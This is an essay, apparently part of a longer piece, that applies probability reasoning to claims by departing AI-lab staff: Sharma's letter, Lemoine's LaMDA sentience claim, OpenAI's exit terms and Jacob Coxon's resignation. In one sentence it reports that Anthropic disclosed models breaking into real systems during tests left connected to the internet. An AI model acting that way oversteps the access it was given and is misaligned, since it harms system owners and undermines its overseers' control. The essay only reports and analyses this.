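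Most of Sharma's letter is a warm goodbye. He praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. He said he had achieved what he wanted to, citing his work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on one of the first AI safety cases. He hoped to write, work with groups and perhaps take a degree in poetry. The famous line, "The world is in peril", introduces a passage about a series of connected crises, of which AI is only one. He criticised Anthropic only once, when he said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He had seen this in himself, in society, and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

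Several headlines gave Mrinank Sharma a more senior title than he held. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* and Business Today (2026) called him head of AI safety, and Eastern Eye ran *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. Anthropic told CNN that he was neither the head of safety nor in charge of the company's broader safeguards. He had led the Safeguards Research team, as NDTV correctly reported beneath its headline. Anthropic had a reason to play down his role, but the correction matters because a head of safety would presumably take part in decisions about every launch, while the leader of a research team might not. The wrong title therefore makes his general remarks seem better informed than they may have been.

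Other coverage changed the content of his criticism. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* presents the letter as evidence that the company had drifted from its founding principles, and discusses it alongside Anthropic's work for the US military and its acceptance of money from authoritarian regimes, neither of which Sharma mentioned. He wrote that he had seen the difficulty throughout his time there, which describes a constant pressure rather than a decline. Tech Brew groups him with Zoë Hitzig and two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI, and concludes that people responsible for keeping AI safe are leaving over ethical concerns, though it acknowledges that their exact reasons varied and describes the co-founders' farewells as amicable.

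Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards. Someone who sees the same failing in himself and in society would probably have written that sentence about almost any employer. If there was a 50% chance of his writing it at a company that had weakened its safeguards and a 40% chance at one that hadn't, the sentence was 1.25 times as likely at the first company, and the reader's estimate should rise from 20% to about 24%.

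Readers could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss Sharma's letter too easily. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called it one of the "wackiest" resignation letters you could read. Gizmodo spent part of its article on sexual assault accusations against a man linked to a book Sharma had recommended, though the accusations have no bearing on Anthropic. It is fair to complain that the letter is vague, but a footnote partly explains why. Sharma named two internal documents in which he had discussed the pressures in more detail, and wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. One was about planning for high-risk situations, and the other about strengthening the company's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability.

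Those documents are a better lead than anything in the headlines. They may describe specific failures, or only make the sort of proposals a conscientious employee writes at a well-run company. Sharma was worth listening to on the subject: his colleague Ethan Perez, who was staying, told *The Telegraph* that Sharma's work had been "critical" to raising safety at Anthropic and other labs, according to Eastern Eye. Anthropic could publish the two documents with the sensitive parts removed, or show them to an outside assessor.

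### Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient

Lemoine does well on several of the earlier checks. He had talked to Google's chatbot LaMDA himself, he published the conversations while they were fresh, and he lost his job. He said that if he hadn't known LaMDA was a computer program, he would have thought it was a young child who happened to know physics (Fortune, 2022). He also said it wanted Google to acknowledge it as an employee, not as property (Axios, *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims*, 2022). When a story spread that he had hired a lawyer for LaMDA, he gave a stranger version, in which LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, 2022).

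His account is still very weak evidence of sentience. Engineers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people describing their feelings, hopes and fears. We would expect a model with no inner life to produce similar sentences when asked about one. The transcript was therefore about equally likely whether or not LaMDA was sentient, so its ratio is close to 1. Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, pointed out that the model could talk just as fluently about being an ice cream dinosaur.

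Editing weakened the evidence further. Lemoine and a collaborator disclosed that they had edited the document "with readability and narrative coherence in mind", as quoted in Mind Matters' *When LaMDA “Talked” to a Google Engineer, Turns Out It Had Help* (2022). Mind Matters is partisan on questions about machine minds, but the disclaimer is Lemoine's own. Someone editing for coherence is likely to remove confused or contradictory replies that would make a reader doubt the speaker.

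Google's replies vary in strength. A vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and the head of responsible innovation, Jen Gennai, looked at Lemoine's evidence and rejected it. Agüera y Arcas had just written in *The Economist* that neural networks were making strides towards consciousness, so he was not closed to the idea. Gabriel also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that Google knew of no one else who had reached Lemoine's conclusion. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because if talking to a program can't show whether it is sentient, hundreds of conversations don't show that LaMDA wasn't. They do count against the idea that its sentience was obvious to anyone who talked to it.

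A reader who gave the claim a 1% chance beforehand and the transcript a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should have ended at 1.2%. Reaching 50% would have required a ratio of 99. Some of the coverage made the claim sound better established. One headline was *Google Fires Engineer Who Warned That Company's AI Reached Sentience*. People normally use "warned" for real dangers, and "claimed" would have left the question open. Google said it fired him for repeatedly violating its data security policies, but the headline could lead readers to assume it fired him for the warning.

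### Why dramatic accounts are the ones we hear

Sharma wrote that he had not expected invitations from podcasts and news programmes. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic seven months later, he posted that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both cases fit newspapers' tendency to report alarming resignations and ignore contented ones, though two posts are too few to establish how attention works in general.

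Selection also affects how much a single accusation should count. Suppose 300 people leave a company in a year. If the company is careful, each has a 1% chance of publicly calling it reckless, and if it is reckless, each has a 3% chance. An accusation from a leaver the reader had picked in advance, such as the head of the testing team, is therefore three times as likely if the company is reckless. But the chance that at least one of the 300 makes the accusation is 95% at the careful company and almost 100% at the reckless one, which is only 1.05 times as likely. Hearing that some former employee has called the company reckless should therefore change hardly anyone's mind. Any stronger evidence has to come from who the person is, what they saw, how many others say the same and what records support them.

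### OpenAI's exit terms

In the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, documents soon confirmed a claim that had sounded improbable. Piper (2024) reported on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that leavers who refused to promise not to criticise the company could lose their vested shares. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Piper wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that leavers couldn't even admit that the agreement existed.

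There were reasons to doubt the claim. Some of the people making it had fallen out with OpenAI, all who held shares had money at stake, and the practice they described was extremely rare. One reader on an online forum assumed the dispute was about unvested shares, then admitted this was wrong after seeing the documents.

But this claim was about the wording of a contract that many former employees had received. If it were false, OpenAI could have quickly refuted it by publishing the standard form, so inventing it would have been a foolish risk. If that makes the likelihood ratio 20, even a reader who started at 5% should have been at about 51% before seeing the agreement.

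Sam Altman replied the next day that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The second claim may be true, but the leavers had alleged only that OpenAI threatened to use it. Most people signed under the pressure, Vox reported, so the company had little occasion to carry out the threat.

Vox published documents on 22 May that confirmed the threat in detail:

- A termination letter told leavers to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep their vested shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed it.
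- In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one leaver asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
- After another leaver refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him instead that he would be unable to take part in future share sales. Such sales are often the only way for staff of a private company to turn shares into money.
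- Incorporation papers for the company that held the equity gave it broad powers to cancel former employees' shares or stop them selling. Altman had signed these papers on 10 April 2023.

Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the provision only about a month earlier. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The documents are much weaker evidence about what Altman knew. According to another Gizmodo article, they suggest that he knew about the threat all along. His signature shows that he could have known and that he was responsible for what he signed. But chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and some don't read every clause. If he was certain to sign knowing about the clause and 50% likely to sign without noticing it, the signature has a ratio of only 2. OpenAI could have explained how the clause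 got there, but it didn't give Vox a direct answer when asked.

On 23 May the company told former employees that their vested shares were safe and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other, CNBC reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees. The leavers had been right about the threat, and the company backed down six days after the first report.

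The episode should also change how readers treat earlier silence. Suppose that, with no threat, former staff would publicly criticise a badly run company 80% of the time and a well-run one 20% of the time. Silence would then be a quarter as likely if the company were badly run, and would cut a reader's suspicion that it was from 20% to 6%. If the threat reduced the chances of criticism to 10% and 5%, silence would cut that suspicion only to 19%. People who took comfort from how few former OpenAI staff had complained before May 2024 were relying on almost no evidence.

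### Acting on a claim that is probably false

A person can be right to investigate a claim they think is probably false. If an inquiry takes 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 20 units if the claim is true, it is worth making when the claim's probability is above 5%, because 5% of 20 is 1. The reader's 43% belief after hearing a single account is well above that threshold. So is the 20% they started with, but in practice an inquiry needs something specific to look for, which the account supplies.

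The 5% threshold applies only if the inquiry would succeed. If the inquiry had a 50% chance of finding the problem in time, the threshold would double to 10%. If the company would launch whatever the inquiry found, the inquiry would avert nothing and no probability would justify it. More expensive responses need a higher probability. Delaying the launch at a cost of 8 to avert the same loss makes sense only if the probability is above 40%.

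A public finding of wrongdoing requires a higher probability of guilt than an investigation does, because its main harm is to people who turn out to be innocent. If wrongly condemning a company does nine times as much harm as failing to condemn a guilty one, a finding is justified only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. Between 5% and 90%, the right course is to investigate without announcing a verdict. Most accounts by departing staff that contain anything specific fall in that range.

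Many useful inquiries take little effort. In May 2024, someone with a job offer from OpenAI could have asked to see the exit papers before accepting, which would have been sensible even if there were only a 1% chance that the departing staff were right. A reader of Sharma's letter could ask Anthropic about the two documents. Google reviewed Lemoine's evidence without having to believe him, which was a proportionate response to an improbable claim from an employee.

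### Two objections to a low threshold

Inquiries themselves damage reputations. People who hear that a regulator is investigating a company assume that something is wrong, and a named manager may never fully recover even if the investigators clear her. Suppose a public inquiry does 5 units of harm when the claim is false, on top of the 1 it costs to run. The inquiry is then worth making only if 20p is greater than 1 + 5(1 − p), which puts the threshold at 24%. An account that raised belief to 43% would still justify the inquiry, but one that left it at 20% no longer would.

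This is a good argument for starting quietly. A confidential request for test logs does little harm to anyone's reputation and keeps the threshold near 5%. But a company can suppress the findings of a confidential inquiry, and outsiders have never seen the full WilmerHale report on Altman's removal. Investigators can reduce that risk by committing in advance to publish their conclusion, while naming individuals only if the evidence meets the higher standard. Refusing to investigate also harms a truthful speaker's reputation by making them look like a crank.

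The other objection is that a large enough claimed loss would justify any inquiry. Departing AI staff sometimes say that human survival is at stake. If that loss would be 10 million times as great as the burden of an inquiry, the inquiry seems justified even at a probability of one in 10 million, and anyone could demand one by describing a terrible enough disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God.

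Part of the answer is to base the calculation on the loss this inquiry would avert, not the largest loss the speaker mentions. Finding out whether a company shortened one test will not by itself prevent a catastrophe. If the inquiry would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million when the claim is true, it averts 10 units, and the threshold is back up to 10%. A speaker can also easily exaggerate the disaster, so the size of the claimed loss shouldn't raise anyone's estimate that the claim is true.

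That doesn't fully answer the objection, because nobody knows whether one in a million is the right figure. At one in 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and almost every complaint would qualify. Comparing inquiries is more reliable than calculating the absolute value of one. An investigator who can run ten inquiries and receives forty requests has to rank them anyway. Most of the forty speakers will say the stakes are enormous, so the investigator can rank the requests by whether an inquiry could find a particular log, memo or contract, and whether anyone would act differently after reading it.

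## Worked example: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and almost unknown, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. His thread went on to get more than 170 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited him when inviting colleagues to a private briefing on the dangers of AI, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

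Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that other researchers had been saying much the same for years. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence for or against what he said.

### What he claimed

In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that the people who make AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity by "the end of the decade". This is partly an observation, since he worked with some of them, but he was also generalising to thousands of people he never met.

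He also said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his reasons, which are that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, clarifies that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

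The other two claims are about the future. He predicted that the companies were heading for self-improving superintelligence that could kill everyone. The day after the thread, he told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

### What he believed before he joined a lab

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that the press got the story backwards. He says Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who took jobs at the labs to change them from inside and then timed his exit for maximum effect. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, so he has a stake in the argument. His main evidence is that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in technology and politics. The college has reportedly received money from funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that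 tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI.

Goertzel is right that Coxon was interested in the danger of AI before he worked on it, so he was not a programmer suddenly horrified by his own work. A *Wall Street Journal* profile, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, reports that he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a circle of London rationalists, an online-based community that prizes rigorous reasoning.

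Coxon's career doesn't fit the infiltration theory. Someone who joined a lab to make it safer would presumably work on safety, or at least argue about it, but Coxon spent three years making models more capable. Will DePue, a former OpenAI colleague, told the *Journal* that Coxon was a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns. A friend recalled trying and failing to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world.

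Knowing that he quit also makes his early contacts look more significant than they were, since people with the same background can stay or leave. Logan Graham also went to parties at Newspeak House, and he now leads Anthropic's testing of its models for threats to national security.

Coxon's general alarm deserves little extra weight because he already held some of it when he joined Anthropic. He says the change was in his confidence that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they ever had to. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he took his concerns to his bosses after incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and considered a safety job at the company, but felt that even this would make him "complicit in the race". The Free Press Journal (2026), however, reports that he had moved into safety research a week before he resigned.

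Joe Benton, who had been on the same British International Mathematical Olympiad team as Coxon, also left Anthropic. He moved from its safety team to METR in late August and later wrote that "we may not survive this". The two men had known each other since they were teenagers, so they may not have reached their views independently, and their exits within a few weeks of each other may be less of a pattern than they seem.

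### The colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon had unusual support from people still working at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct about what staff believe, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal.

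These replies are good evidence that some senior staff sincerely hold the belief, but they don't confirm Coxon's date. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, whereas "the end of the decade" means about 2030. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030. Someone who puts the risk at 4% does believe that AI could kill everyone by then, but most readers of the thread probably imagined a higher number.

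The replies also don't show how common the belief is. All three men work on safety or oversight, which attracts people who already fear AI. Marks presumably knows the senior people around him better than those in sales or data centres. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) says he thinks a substantial group at the leading labs shares Coxon's views, but he isn't sure it is a majority. Lambert is an AI researcher who considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He also complains that lab staff work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. If he is right, Coxon described his colleagues accurately, but their shared belief is weaker evidence of danger.

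A survey can correct for who chooses to post on X. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. She notes that the 10% is close to Hubinger's figure. But that question had no deadline and also covered permanent loss of human power, so Hubinger's claim was much more alarming.

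The larger follow-up, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), is the best survey of the field. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and the typical answers were again 5% and 10%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The typical answer was 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years.

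| Source | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Williams, OpenAI | 70%, without regulation or a slowdown | human extinction | apparently the next decade |
| Grace and colleagues, typical researcher | 5% | extinction or permanent loss of human power | next 100 years |

So it is common for AI researchers to think that AI could be catastrophic, but uncommon for them to think this could happen within a few years. But only about 15% of the people invited to take the survey did so, they answered in 2023, and most did not work at the companies Coxon was describing. An anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a question about 2030, would test his claim directly.

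### What he gave up and what he kept

Coxon doesn't seem to have had a grievance. He had raised his concerns with his managers, and there is no report of a firing, a blocked promotion or a personal dispute.

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, that staff had to stay for six before any shares vested, and that he therefore no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had stayed two more months, until November, he would have owned some shares at about the time Anthropic went public. The listing made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Nobody has published the size of his grant, but someone who wanted only money and attention could have had both by waiting. By the logic of costly signals, his early departure is fairly good evidence that he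 meant what he wrote.

Some critics dispute the four months. Townhall (2026) quotes the commentator Jordan Schachtel, who says that Coxon spent less than two months at Anthropic and cites a photograph of him at a conference on 8 July. If Schachtel is relying on a badge that shows an old employer's name, the photograph proves little, because people register for conferences well in advance. Mint's report that Coxon joined in May fits the four months, but that date may also have come from Coxon. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter listed him as an Anthropic employee in July, which shows only that he was there for more than five weeks. If Schachtel is right, Coxon gave Axios a false figure and was further from owning any shares than he said, but he still gave up the same grant.

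Coxon also kept his OpenAI shares, he told Axios. They would gain value if his warnings convinced investors that AI will soon be immensely powerful, and lose value if governments slowed the companies down as he wanted. In November a private funding round reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). At Stanford that month, Coxon called his stake "blood money" but said he was keeping it, adding, "I like money, bro." People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

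He hasn't named the organisations, and nobody can check the promise until he can sell. He made the promise after public ridicule, so it is weak evidence of what motivated him in September. His remark about liking money is unflattering, but it makes the Anthropic shares a larger sacrifice, because giving up money is harder for someone who wants it.

Coxon's career plans give him another personal interest. Goertzel notes that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation, and in November he was planning to join a nonprofit. Fame helps with that kind of career, though the work probably pays much less than the job he left.

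Critics also point to money Coxon received earlier. Goertzel says a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, awarded Coxon $20,159 in 2022. Moskovitz is a major funder of AI safety work and an early investor in Anthropic. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, and Goertzel concedes that records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public. If the award is real, it confirms that Coxon was interested in AI safety before he joined OpenAI, but not that anyone was directing him four years later, after he had spent most of that time building models.

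### Who helped him publicise it

On 9 September the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with "any third parties" on his whistleblowing and going public. Coxon answered, "Not at all."

That answer doesn't fit what he has told other journalists. He told the *Journal* that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified his statements. One of them, Kokotajlo, reportedly told him before he left that quitting was the right decision. Coxon later told *The Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. According to RedState, he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said this happened afterwards. His narrower denial to the *Post* could be true even though "not at all" was too sweeping.

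The critics have good reason to think some people knew in advance. The *Journal* had an exclusive that Coxon had arranged before posting. Townhall reports that the account had previously attracted almost no attention, yet within 15 minutes three well-known advocates of AI regulation had reposted the thread: Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. The 14th person to repost it worked for Coefficient Giving, another of Moskovitz's organisations. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups of his plan beforehand, perhaps that morning, and asked for help, which Lambert considers normal practice. But someone could have sent round a link in the first few minutes, so the timing alone doesn't prove that Coxon's account is false.

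On 24 September the publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. According to Asianet Newsable, the report cited two people familiar with the arrangement and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. The firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's publicity. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires.

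RedState treats the email as proof that the Fox News denial was false. That would be right if Coxon already knew about the firm's work when he spoke to Baier, but the published details don't include the time of the email or the conversation. A publicist hoping to win a client could also have sent such an email. The two sources make that less likely, so the firm was probably helping him by the day after the thread. No public evidence shows that it helped him plan or write the thread. Its clients include Timnit Gebru and the Ford Foundation as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, so the client list doesn't point to a single agenda.

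| Disputed point | Where the claim comes from | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Four months at Anthropic or fewer than two | Coxon's interview with Axios; Schachtel's reading of a photograph | Anthropic's employment record |
| The 2022 scholarship | The Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings | Good Ventures' grant records, or Coxon's confirmation |
| Help before the post | Coxon's own accounts; the times of the first reposts | Dated messages from the group chat |
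| The communications firm's role | Two unnamed people and one email | A contract, or a statement from the firm |

All four points remain unverified. They matter for claims that depend on Coxon's word alone, such as how long he worked at Anthropic and why he left. If one of his answers proves misleading, readers should want more support for those claims. The dispute has almost no bearing on what other AI developers believe, because Hubinger, Marks and Williams spoke for themselves.

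### What a pretraining researcher could see

DePue told the *Journal* that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else then trains it how to behave. Most safety tests and release decisions come after pretraining, so Coxon's job let him see little of the work he was criticising. He had some contact with safety research, as a co-author of an OpenAI study on how neural networks work internally. He had spent most of the three years at OpenAI, so he knew it far better than Anthropic.

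He acknowledged this limit, telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and that his concern was about the future. The admission is easy to believe because it weakened his case.

It most weakens any reading of the thread as saying that Anthropic broke its own rules. It also makes his claim about cutting corners a prediction about Anthropic, since he had no example from there. It doesn't affect his description of colleagues' beliefs, because a person can learn what colleagues fear without attending a launch meeting. It also doesn't affect his forecast about superintelligence, which never depended on misconduct.

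Anthropic's defenders shouldn't make too much of the admission, because someone who spent four months in pretraining could easily have missed a shortened test on another team. His charge against OpenAI is about attitudes, and he can't have known how most of the company's roughly 10,000 people felt about the stakes.

### How his account has changed since September

Hindsight can do little to distort a warning about something that hasn't happened, but it could affect Coxon's memories of his own doubts. For example, he said that he took note when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, but he described this only after his own resignation. His signature on the July letter is better evidence of his earlier views, since it shows that he supported tools for slowing AI development six weeks before he resigned.

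In October he testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He called the companies "extremely reckless" but said only that "maybe" some kind of slowdown was needed at the frontier, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined protesters outside its headquarters. He told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement and accused it of planning to start as early as 2027.

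That accusation is more specific than anything reported from the September thread, and he made it ten weeks after leaving. He may have learned of such a plan at work, or he may have inferred it from the company's public statements. Readers should ask him which before treating the accusation as inside information.

### A verdict on each claim

*AI developers believe that it could kill everyone.* This is true of many of them, including some of the most senior. Readers can accept it without trusting Coxon, because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement in 2023 that called extinction from AI a risk to take as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. No one has shown that most developers think it could happen by 2030.

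*Neither company acts responsibly.* Coxon's testimony doesn't establish this. When Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct", he was agreeing about what staff believe, though news reports often quote him as if he had endorsed the whole thread. He went on to write that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's verdict. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". For a reader who thinks it is irresponsible to keep building without one, that sentence is better evidence than anything Coxon saw.

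Coxon and Amodei mostly disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If a less careful company would take its place, continuing may be the responsible choice. Coxon told Axios that people at the labs can have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps them justify pushing ahead. Neither man can show what a rival would do. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

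*Future systems will improve themselves and could kill us.* This is possible, but working at a lab doesn't give Coxon much special authority on it. He argues that recursive self-improvement could compress decades of research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. Lambert replies that this underestimates how often people are the bottleneck, both in building models and in deciding where to spend resources. He expects AI to become superhuman in more fields but remain weak at intuition and creativity, so automating research will bring smaller gains than lab staff expect. He grants that these researchers have often been right before, but says their next forecast could still be wrong. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the labs, also questioned Coxon's predictions and called talk of armageddon irresponsible, though he admired Coxon's courage. Coxon's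 forecast is specific enough that it should count against him if no such systems exist by the end of 2027.

*Racing leads companies to cut corners.* This is probably true as a tendency. Jeremy Hadfield, who was still at Anthropic, had written in July that he had seen the pace put pressure on labs to cut corners. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems, during tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Leaving them connected was a lapse, but the disclosure doesn't show that haste caused it. Coxon's "have to" is too strong, because both companies paused some training that summer to investigate such incidents. But Nolan reports that by 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one, so a pause doesn't show that the pressure has gone.

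### Neither a whistleblower nor a front for a campaign

Supporters and critics both call Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejects the word. He told the *Journal* that he had revealed no company secrets and was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss privately. His description is more accurate, since he produced no document and described no hidden incident. Calling him a whistleblower leads readers to expect evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic that he says he doesn't have. It also makes him easier to dismiss, because critics can point out that he exposed nothing.

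"Coordinated campaign" is wrong in a different way, because it suggests that an organisation supplied the message or manufactured the response. Coxon did coordinate with others. He took advice, arranged a newspaper exclusive, had help from sympathetic advocates and probably had a communications firm working for him by the next day. But he had been interested in the danger since school, and his colleagues confirmed what he wrote about their beliefs. Obsolete argues that no fake grassroots campaign could produce more than 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. That is a good point about the scale of the response, though a few early reposts may well have helped the thread start spreading.

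Lambert's phrase, "opportunistic media coordination", fits the evidence better. He thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the thread to travel so far.
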